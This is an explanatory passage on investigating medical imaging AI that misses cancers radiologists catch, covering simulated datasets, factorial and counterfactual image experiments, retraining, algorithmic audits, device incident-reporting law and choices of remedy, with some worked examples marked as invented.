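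*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes M-SYNTH, a dataset for testing AI. It contains 1,200 digital breasts, 300 at each of four densities, and half of the cases contain one spiculated mass. The researchers varied the mass's radius (5, 7 or 9 mm), its density relative to glandular tissue (1.0, 1.06 or 1.1) and the radiation dose (20% to 100% of the recommended amount). The largest masses did not fit in the two densest kinds of breast, which leaves 30 combinations of breast density, mass radius and mass density. With 300 images of each combination at each of five doses, the dataset has 45,000 images.

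Sizikova and colleagues trained a small network on some of these images and tested it on others. It detected large masses and dense masses more easily, and usually did worst in dense breasts. Radiation dose made little difference. A network trained on 410 real mammograms did worse on the simulated images overall, but the trends were similar. This suggests that simulation can show what makes a lesion harder for a network to detect, even when the absolute scores are unreliable.

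The results for each combination are less precise than the total suggests, because the researchers tested each one on 50 images. If half contained a mass, an area under the curve of 0.80 would be uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. The network also received images of only 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel covered about a millimetre of the breast, so most of the fine lines around a spiculated mass would have disappeared.

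A newer FDA collection, T-SYNTH, adds tomosynthesis. In *T-SYNTH*, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) made 4,500 images with a lesion and 4,500 without, and again found that small lesions, faint lesions and dense breasts lowered detection. They argue that their method isolates these features as causes, because the groups are balanced and the digital breasts control for other differences. This seems right for the size and density of the lesion. It is less convincing for breast density, because the denser digital breasts are also smaller. In M-SYNTH, dense breasts are 3.5 cm thick under compression and fatty ones are 6 cm, so a difference in detection could come from either density or size.

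Neither collection would establish why the AI missed the distortion. Both contain only masses, and M-SYNTH places them at random among sites near the milk-producing glands, not deliberately at the edge. *A framework for simulation of temporal evolution and longitudinal studies* describes software that lets the user set a lesion's exact position, which would help. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* warns that M-SYNTH cannot fully replace real patient data. The published tests also used research networks. *In Silico Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Dataset for the Comparative Analysis* found very few studies that used simulated data to detect or classify breast lesions with deep learning. Using simulated data to explain why a commercial product missed cancers that radiologists caught would be new.

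### Separating position, density and lesion type

The edits to the missed image suggested that position was the cause. But the investigator changed only the position and density, so the edits do not show whether a mass in the same place would also have scored low. A factorial design tests every combination of the suspected causes, so two positions, two kinds of tissue and two lesion types give eight combinations.

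The investigator chooses 20 normal mammograms that have both fatty and dense tissue at the edge and in the centre. Adding each of the eight lesions separately to every mammogram produces 160 edited examinations. All the lesions are the same size, and the investigator adjusts the distortions and masses until radiologists flag them about equally often. Each mammogram also gets a sham edit at all four sites. If the sham edits alone raise the score, the software is responding to the editing.

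| Average score (invented) | Edge, dense tissue | Edge, fatty tissue | Centre, dense tissue | Centre, fatty tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distortion** | 8 | 14 | 42 | 50 |
| **Mass** | 52 | 60 | 58 | 66 |

Tissue density has a small effect. Moving a lesion from dense to fatty tissue adds 6 to 8 points, regardless of the lesion's location or type.

Position and lesion type can't be judged separately. Moving a distortion from the edge to the centre adds an average of 35 points, but moving a mass adds only 6. The difference between these effects is called an interaction:

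(42 + 50 − 8 − 14) / 2 − (58 + 66 − 52 − 60) / 2 = 35 − 6 = 29.

The software can detect masses at the edge and distortions in the centre, but it fails on distortions at the edge, so the failure depends on both type and position. An investigator who only moved the distortion to the centre would have seen the software detect it and blamed position alone. Replacing the distortion with a mass at the edge would have wrongly suggested that type alone was the cause.

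The estimate is reasonably precise even with 20 mammograms, because each one is compared with itself. If individual scores vary independently around the averages with a standard deviation of 12, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about ±7 points. Compression of scores near the ends of the scale can also produce an interaction, but this one remains large if the investigator treats the scores as probabilities and converts them to log-odds, which stretch out those ends.

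The lesion type is the hardest of the three features to control. In the study by van Winkel and colleagues, radiologists agreed poorly on lesion type even for real cancers (kappa 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). If radiologists can't agree that an inserted distortion is a distortion, the top row of the table is very weak evidence.

The factorial result shows how the network responds to these images, but not why it learned to respond that way. The training set might have had too few examples of edge distortions, or the developer might have cropped the edges of the training images. The result also needs to be confirmed in real cancers, using the earlier rule for calling something a blind spot.

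### Pairs with and without the finding

Inserted distortions may not look realistic, so it is useful to check the result by erasing real ones. This is the occlusion test described earlier, except that an image generator fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. If, for example, erasing a distortion lowers the score by an average of 33 points in the centre of the breast but only 3 at the edge, the network is making little use of real distortions at the edge, which agrees with the factorial result. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of position from other differences between the women with central distortions and those with distortions at the edge.

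Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, describe a suitable generator. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, on normal mammograms only. To erase a lesion, the model starts with noise inside a box around it. After each step, the method restores everything outside the box:

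*x*<sub>t−1</sub> = *M* × (original with matching noise) + (1 − *M*) × (newly generated image).

Here *M* is 1 outside the box and 0 inside it, so the new tissue has to fit its surroundings, and the surroundings should stay the same.

To check the images, the researchers asked a radiologist with more than 35 years' experience to rate 70 generated mammograms and 30 real normal ones without knowing which were which. The generated ones got slightly lower ratings, both for how real they looked and for how healthy the tissue in the box looked. Six radiologists then rated 100 generated images and found them less convincing when the erased area was large. The method is therefore better suited to small lesions, and many of the cancers that AI misses are small.

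These ratings measure whether an image looks real, but an investigator also needs to know whether anything besides the intended feature changed. Radiologists can check this by viewing each pair side by side, without the box, and marking every difference. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses three automatic tests. The first regenerates an image without changing anything, and the second makes a change and then undoes it. Both should reproduce the original. The third uses separate classifiers to check that the intended feature changed and the others did not.

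The third test can reveal problems that a convincing image would hide. When Xing and colleagues changed the direction from which an X-ray appeared to have been taken, the new view was detected in 99.6% of images, but the result from the classifier for fluid around the lungs matched the original label in only 72.6%. Their method may have added or removed fluid in some images. However, three other methods had similar results, so the classifier may have made many of the errors.

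An artificial lesion may still be unsafe to use even if radiologists can't tell it from a real one. In *LesionStudio* (2026), which inserts lesions into emission tomography scans, a physician found 26 of 30 inserted lesions and could not distinguish them from real ones (area under the curve 0.49, with a confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.64). That interval is wide, and a network may respond to traces of the insertion that no physician would notice. In the blurring study, for instance, losing fine detail affected networks but hardly affected how radiologists read soft tissue lesions.

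The method used by Garcia and colleagues carries this risk. They shrank the mammograms to fit 512 × 512 pixels before editing them and enlarged them afterwards, which can soften the whole image. A score could fall because of the softening even if the lesion had no effect. Shrinking and enlarging the original in the same way fixes this, because both images in the pair then lose the same detail.

Garcia and colleagues did not compare the classifiers' scores within pairs, because they thought the results would reveal little about what a classifier had learned. Their concern is reasonable for a single pair, but averages over many pairs, with a sham edit for each, should be more informative. Nobody seems to have used generated pairs yet to investigate cancers that AI missed and radiologists caught.

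### Retraining the network

If the developer suspects that the network saw too few edge distortions in training, the most direct test is to add more, or outline the existing ones more accurately, and retrain it. Retraining alone changes some scores, so the developer also needs a control, such as a version trained with the same number of extra cancers of ordinary kinds. The developer can train each version several times from different random starting weights, and should then test them all on unseen cases, with thresholds that give the same false alarm rate.

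The table continues the invented case. It compares the original network with the version trained on extra edge distortions.

| Unseen cancers | Missed before | Repaired | Newly missed | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 edge distortions | 25 | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| 600 other cancers | 84 | 21 | 17 | 80 |

If retraining had made no real difference to the detection of edge distortions, a split as uneven as 14 repairs to 2 new misses would occur less than 1% of the time. The control version still misses 23 of the 60, so the improvement probably comes from the added distortions. But there are also 17 new misses among the other cancers, which the total of 80 does not show. Radiologists should check whether those 17 share a feature before anyone installs the update.

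Fixing the misses by adding training examples doesn't prove that a shortage of examples caused them. The extra examples might compensate for another fault, such as cropping that often removed the edge of the breast. To test whether cropping was the cause, the developer would retrain the model on the original examples without cropping them.

A retraining experiment must compare sensitivity at a fixed false alarm rate, because a network can detect more cancers just by flagging more images. Garcia and colleagues added 1,410 of their lesion-free images to the training data for four networks, to teach them what the same breast looks like without the lesion. Sensitivity rose in all four networks, but specificity fell in three. In the network with the largest gain, sensitivity rose from 63.5% to 68.1% while specificity fell from 82.6% to 78.2%, which is much like the effect of lowering the threshold.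 With specificity fixed at 80%, sensitivity rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points across the four networks. Garcia and colleagues don't report which lesions the networks newly detected or newly missed.

Wiedeman and colleagues added simulated images to real training data and report better detection of real lesions at every false alarm rate, especially in dense breasts and those with scattered gland tissue. But results varied substantially between test runs, probably because the test set was small. Earlier research also supports using synthetic images. Wu, Wu and Lotter (2020), in *Synthesizing lesions using contextual GANs improves breast cancer classification on mammograms*, improved a classifier with images in which they had added or removed lesions. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (2022) is closer to a targeted repair, because the researchers generated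 images of dense breasts specifically to improve detection in them. None of these studies started from cancers that radiologists had caught and an AI product had missed.

### What a hospital can do without the developer

A hospital can run the first three experiments on a closed commercial product if the product accepts altered files. The hospital should use a separate test installation, so that no altered image can enter a patient's record, and check that its contract allows the tests.

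| Experiment | What the hospital needs | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the missed image | Original files, editing software and a score for the region | Finding out where inside the network the response changed |
| Inserting lesions | Normal mammograms, an insertion tool and radiologists to check the results | Comparing the inserted lesions with those in the training data |
| Generating pairs | An image generator and radiologists to check the results | Using the network's weights to guide the changes |
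| Retraining | Unseen cases for the final test | The weights, the training data and the retraining itself |

The third row covers two kinds of generated image. To erase a lesion from an image, a hospital needs only a generator, and Garcia and colleagues have published their code. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of eye scans, instead looks for small, realistic changes that alter a classifier's decision. This could reveal what the missed distortion lacked, but it usually requires access to the classifier's weights.

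The way a product reports its scores can also hide the result. The Transpara scale in *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* has no scores between 0 and 27, so the first five versions in the table of edits might all have scored 0 on it. In that case, the hospital would have detected only the effect of moving the distortion to the centre. If the product gives no score for an unmarked region, the hospital can still count how many inserted lesions get a mark, but it will need many more images to detect the same effect.

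A hospital can't retrain a closed product, but it can independently test a version the developer has retrained. To do this, it should keep some of its edge distortions out of any data it sends to the developer. If the developer trains on all of them, the new version may flag them because it was trained on them, and the hospital will have no cases left to test whether the repair works on new patients.

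## Reporting the case and correcting the system

A hospital that confirms a miss has the images, the biopsy result and the radiologists' readings, but usually only the developer can change the software, and the developer may never hear about the case. Correcting a weakness depends on getting the evidence from the hospital to the developer, and the law requires only part of that exchange.

### The medical algorithmic audit

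*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure that hospitals and developers can both follow. It distinguishes an error, which may happen only once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. A blind spot is a failure mode that the difficulty of the cases can't explain. The paper also counts a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way, such as flagging a cancer case only because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast.

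The audit has six stages:

1. The auditors define the task, the patients the software is meant for and the benefit the clinic expects from it.
2. They trace the path from the scanner to the medical decision and list what could go wrong at each step.
3. They gather the evidence, including the software version, earlier test results, a description of the training data and a record of how images reach the network.
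4. They review every known error, measure performance in subgroups and try images designed to make the system fail.
5. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and choose a remedy.
6. They write a report, share it with users and developers, and plan the next audit.

The second stage uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. The auditors score each possible failure for its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect before it does harm, then combine the scores, usually by multiplying them. Suppose a product tends to give low scores to distortions at the edge of the breast, and the auditors score this failure 4 out of 4 for severity and 2 for frequency. If two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI result, detection is easy and scores 1, for a combined score of 8. If nobody reads the examinations the AI scores low, detection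 scores 4 and the combined score is 32, although the software is the same. Liu and colleagues stress that these combined scores only rank risks and don't measure safety.

A full audit for every missed cancer would be excessive. The auditors can instead add a single miss to the other errors they review in the fourth stage, where a radiologist can check whether it resembles any of them.

### The hip fracture audit

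In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) carried out such an audit on software that looks for hip fractures on X-rays. They had trained the software on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. On 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, its area under the curve was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

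Part of that lead came from the scoring. The researchers counted a radiologist's answer as positive only if it was "definitely fracture". When they also counted uncertain answers as positive, the radiologists' figure rose to 0.985.

At its preset threshold of 0.62, the software made ten errors in 400 images, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. The auditors found nothing alarming in the subgroups they had defined in advance, such as age, sex and fracture type. A radiologist then looked through the errors and noticed several bones that were abnormal for reasons other than a fracture, such as Paget's disease, which disrupts bone structure. The auditors rechecked all the images and found six such hips. The software had got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of the whole set.

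With three errors in six cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The auditors also counted the same errors that had led them to notice the pattern. Abnormal bone is a good candidate for a blind spot, but this would need testing on new patients. The researchers say they aimed to discover possible weaknesses, not to prove them statistically.

One error fitted none of the groups: the software missed a badly displaced fracture that any doctor should have seen. Yet its area under the curve for both moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000 after rounding. If the researchers compared these fractures with all 200 unbroken hips, the missed one must have scored higher than nearly all of those hips but still below the threshold. The network may have responded to the fracture, but too weakly to flag it.

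Heatmaps suggested another explanation. The network seemed to focus on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, part of a smooth curve that radiologists also check. In this patient, the displaced pieces may have lined up to form a false curve. The researchers acknowledge that they can determine little from a single error.

At a second hospital, Stanford in California, the software's sensitivity at the preset threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, and it missed ten of the 40 fractures in a set of 81 images. The area under the curve was still 0.980. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to about 97% but reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. The researchers chose the new threshold on the same 81 images, so it would need testing on others. The mammography software in Aberdeen had the opposite problem, because its preset threshold produced far too many flags.

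The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* quotes Oakden-Rayner as saying that the risks were "only detected via audit". This is true of the risk with abnormal bones, which nobody had thought to define as a subgroup. But an ordinary test at another hospital revealed the threshold problem without any review of individual errors.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

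A missed cancer falls mainly under the law on medical devices, which puts most of the duties on manufacturers.

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer's usual deadline** | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| **Death or unexpected serious decline in health** | 10 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| **Urgent danger to others** | 2 days | 2 days | 5 working days |
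| **Hospital's duty** | Depends on the country | Voluntary reports to the regulator | 10 working days for deaths and serious injuries |

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets the EU deadlines, which are outer limits that run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident counts must report it anyway, and can send an incomplete report first. Some countries add duties for hospitals. Norway, for example, requires healthcare facilities to report serious incidents, according to *How to report a serious incident*, guidance from its medical products agency, NoMA.

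The British deadlines took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and doctors can report through its Yellow Card scheme. In the United States, manufacturers report to the FDA, and the five-day limit applies when they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm or when the FDA asks for a faster report. American hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions that harmed no one.

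After reporting a serious incident in the EU, the manufacturer must investigate it, assess the risk and send the authority a final report. It must tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect the investigation. A developer that wants to retrain the network immediately should therefore inform the authority first and keep the old version intact. If the manufacturer takes corrective action, it must send users a public notice that explains the fault "without understating the level of risk". The authority can demand documents or start its own investigation.

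The 15-day reporting deadline still applies, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 30 days for certain serious incidents, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026).

The EU's AI Act has its own incident reporting rules with similar deadlines, but they would not cover an ordinary missed cancer. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the Act requires manufacturers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the software missed far more cancers in women of one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to consider whether that was unlawful discrimination.

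The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, changed the dates for the AI Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers only the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements. The incident rules are in a different chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably won't affect medical software in practice before 2028.

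Hospitals and other users would have 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident under draft guidance on those rules, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

### Why a caught cancer may never be reported

If a radiologist catches the cancer on the same examination, the woman is recalled as she would have been without the AI. Nobody is harmed, so staff may see no reason to file a report.

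In the EU, a cancer missed by AI may legally count as a serious incident even if the patient wasn't harmed. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the device law's definition of an incident, which includes any "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device". An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious decline in health, and a missed cancer could easily have led to either.

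It is harder to say whether the software malfunctioned. If the manufacturer states a sensitivity of 90%, users should expect the software to miss about one cancer in ten, and the manufacturer can argue that a single miss is normal performance. One miss can't show that the true sensitivity is below 90%. The same question arises under American rules, which define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended.

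Liu and colleagues recommend reporting near misses anyway, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards. This argument is strong in breast screening, where two radiologists at one hospital may catch nearly every cancer of a kind that the software misses, while another hospital uses the same software to clear low-scoring examinations without a human reader. The first hospital then has evidence of a risk to patients at the second. A cancer missed at the second hospital might not be found for two or three years, and even then nobody may check the software's score.

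But reporting every miss individually could overwhelm a regulator. In screening studies, radiologists caught five to eight cancers per 10,000 women that the AI had missed. At that rate, a programme that screens two million women a year would file 1,000 to 1,600 reports. Most would describe small or faint cancers that the software was expected to miss occasionally.

It would make more sense for hospitals to report a miss individually if it involved a technical fault that could affect other patients, if the software gave a very low score to a cancer that most blinded readers flagged, or if it resembled earlier misses. They could count the rest and report the totals. EU law already requires something similar of manufacturers, who must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents above the expected rate. But a manufacturer can calculate that rate only if hospitals tell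 it how many cancers the software assessed and how many it missed.

### What registries can add

Databases of incident reports can't show how often a product fails. A product with 50 reports may be worse than one with five, or it may have more customers or be used in hospitals that report more carefully. A registry can solve this problem by collecting results from every examination, including those where the software was right.

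The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry monitors imaging software at participating sites, partly by comparing the software's output with radiologists' reports. These comparisons can quickly reveal a change after a software update. They are less useful for explaining missed cancers unless the registry also receives biopsy results, because many disagreements have nothing to do with cancer.

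A registry of missed cancers would also need follow-up data, to include cancers that radiologists overlooked, and a record of the exact software version and threshold used for each examination. Its main benefit would be the number of cases it could pool. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would need ten years to collect the 60 cancers in the earlier example of a suspected blind spot, and the software would probably change several times in that period. Ten such hospitals could collect them in one year if they all used the same version.

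### What a useful case report contains

The table shows how a hospital might report the invented distortion from the previous section, which scored 9, below the threshold of 40. The other details in the table are also invented.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps others judge |
|---|---|---|
| Product and use | Name, version, installation date, threshold of 40, used as an aid to two readers | Whether the same settings are in use elsewhere |
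| Images | Machine model and software version, four views, no earlier mammograms sent to the AI | Whether the software lacked information or received unusual images |
| Cancer | Invasive, 12 mm, biopsy site marked on both views | Whether the reference standard is sound |
| AI output | Highest score in the examination 22, score at the cancer 9, no marks | How far the cancer was from being flagged |
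| Original reading | Both radiologists flagged it before seeing the AI result, and both had earlier mammograms | Whether humans had an advantage |
| Blind rereading | Four of five new readers flagged it using only the software's inputs | How visible the cancer was |
| Appearance | Distortion in dense tissue at the edge of the breast | Which other cancers might be similar |
| Technical checks | No fault found, same score on rerun, next version gave 12 | Whether a fault or an update explains the miss |
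| Similar cases | Nine others found, three missed, two other groupings tried | Whether there may be a pattern |
| Suspected cause | Combination of position and lesion type, supported by edited images but untested on new cancers | How far the explanation has been tested |
| Effect on the patient | Recalled at the normal time | Whether there was harm or delay |
| Action | Manufacturer informed, readers told, review planned in three months | What has already changed |
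| Files | Originals stored at the hospital, contact named | Whether anyone else can check the result |

The entry on similar cases is the most useful for telling a chance miss from a blind spot. It should include groupings that showed no pattern, so that others can correct for multiple comparisons. If a check wasn't done, the report should record that, because readers could take an empty field to mean the result was normal.

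Hospitals also have to remove information that identifies the patient, but they should keep the parts of the image header that record the machine and its software. In Aberdeen, those details connected the jump in flags to an update.

### Choosing a lasting remedy

Temporary measures can protect patients during the investigation, but a lasting remedy needs to suit the cause. If the miss looks like a chance error, the best response may be to record it and leave the software alone. A technical fault requires fixing the equipment, the settings or the way images reach the software. For example, Liu and colleagues suggest standardising or removing X-ray markers that confuse the network.

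| Remedy | Main side effect | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Warn readers about a type of cancer | Readers may dismiss correct marks or recall more healthy women | Whether readers catch more unmarked cancers of this type without dismissing more correct marks |
| Lower the threshold | More false alarms | Sensitivity and false alarms on new cases from every type of machine |
| Exclude a patient group | Those patients lose any benefit from the AI | Whether the right patients are excluded, and how many of their cancers readers find |
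| Retrain the network | New misses among cancers it used to flag | Old and new versions on the same unseen cases, compared one by one |
| Withdraw the software | Loss of cancers that only the AI would have flagged, and more work for readers | Cancer detection, recalls and interval cancers before and after |

The easiest remedy is to warn radiologists, but the warning has to be specific, because a general warning that AI can miss cancers gives them nothing particular to look for. If they know that the software tends to miss distortions at the edge of the breast, for example, they can look there again.

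Lowering the threshold worked reasonably well for the hip software at Stanford because the network still gave most fractures higher scores than unbroken hips. It would do little to catch cancers that score no higher than normal tissue. Before changing the threshold, the investigator can check for this by plotting the scores for the affected cancers alongside those for women without cancer.

Excluding a group works only if staff can identify the patients before the software runs. A screening service can exclude women with implants because it can record them in advance, but it would have to find an edge distortion before it could exclude a woman for having one. For the hip software, Liu and colleagues suggest excluding patients with deformed bones if further cases confirm the problem. They also warn that exclusions could create a two-tier service. In breast screening, two people could still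 read the excluded women's scans, but in the MASAI trial, reading by two people found fewer cancers than AI-supported reading.

Retraining, described in the previous section, is the only remedy in the table that can improve how the network responds to the lesion. If retraining changes the product substantially, regulators may have to review it again, so hospitals could wait months for the update and would need another remedy in the meantime.

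Withdrawing the software makes sense when the risk is serious and no safeguard can control it. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the software. This avoids arguments during a crisis, but a limit on overall sensitivity would rarely reveal a blind spot. If the software missed 10% of most cancers but 50% of a type that makes up one in 20, its overall sensitivity would be 88% instead of 90%, a difference that a single hospital could easily attribute to chance. A hard stop works better for sudden failures, such as a collapse in the flag rate after a machine update. For a suspected blind spot, the service would need a separate limit for that type of cancer and enough cases to measure the software's sensitivity to it.

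### Who should share what, and who is responsible

Hospitals hold the images and the biopsy results but may not be allowed to share them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could not release the hip X-rays because of their agreement with the health authority that controlled the data. They offered to share the software's outputs and the radiologists' answers with identifying details removed. Other researchers could use these to check the statistics, but not to look for a different explanation in the images.

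Developers want to protect the network's design and weights, and their training data are commercially valuable. Liu and colleagues partly accept these concerns. They argue that auditors can get most of the benefit by running new cases through the software and seeing the results, without access to the code. They also consider the full training data a low priority and ask instead for a detailed description of their contents. Ben Glocker, a co-author, worked part-time for Kheiron, whose software was tested in Aberdeen.

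That compromise should be enough to find out which cancers the software misses. It is less adequate for finding out why, because some of the tests described earlier, such as retraining, need the developer's help. A reasonable arrangement would let the hospital run its own tests and require the developer to carry out specific internal checks when its results suggest a blind spot.

Regulators can obtain more information than hospitals can. In the EU, the authority can demand the documents it needs to assess the risk, but this power helps only after someone reports the problem. The law makes the manufacturer responsible for investigating serious incidents, while Liu and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for monitoring and audits. They leave open who should carry out the audits, since few people have both the clinical and the technical skills. The Royal Australian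 and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a suitably trained radiologist to carry them out regularly. Staff would then at least have a named person to tell when they catch a cancer the software missed.
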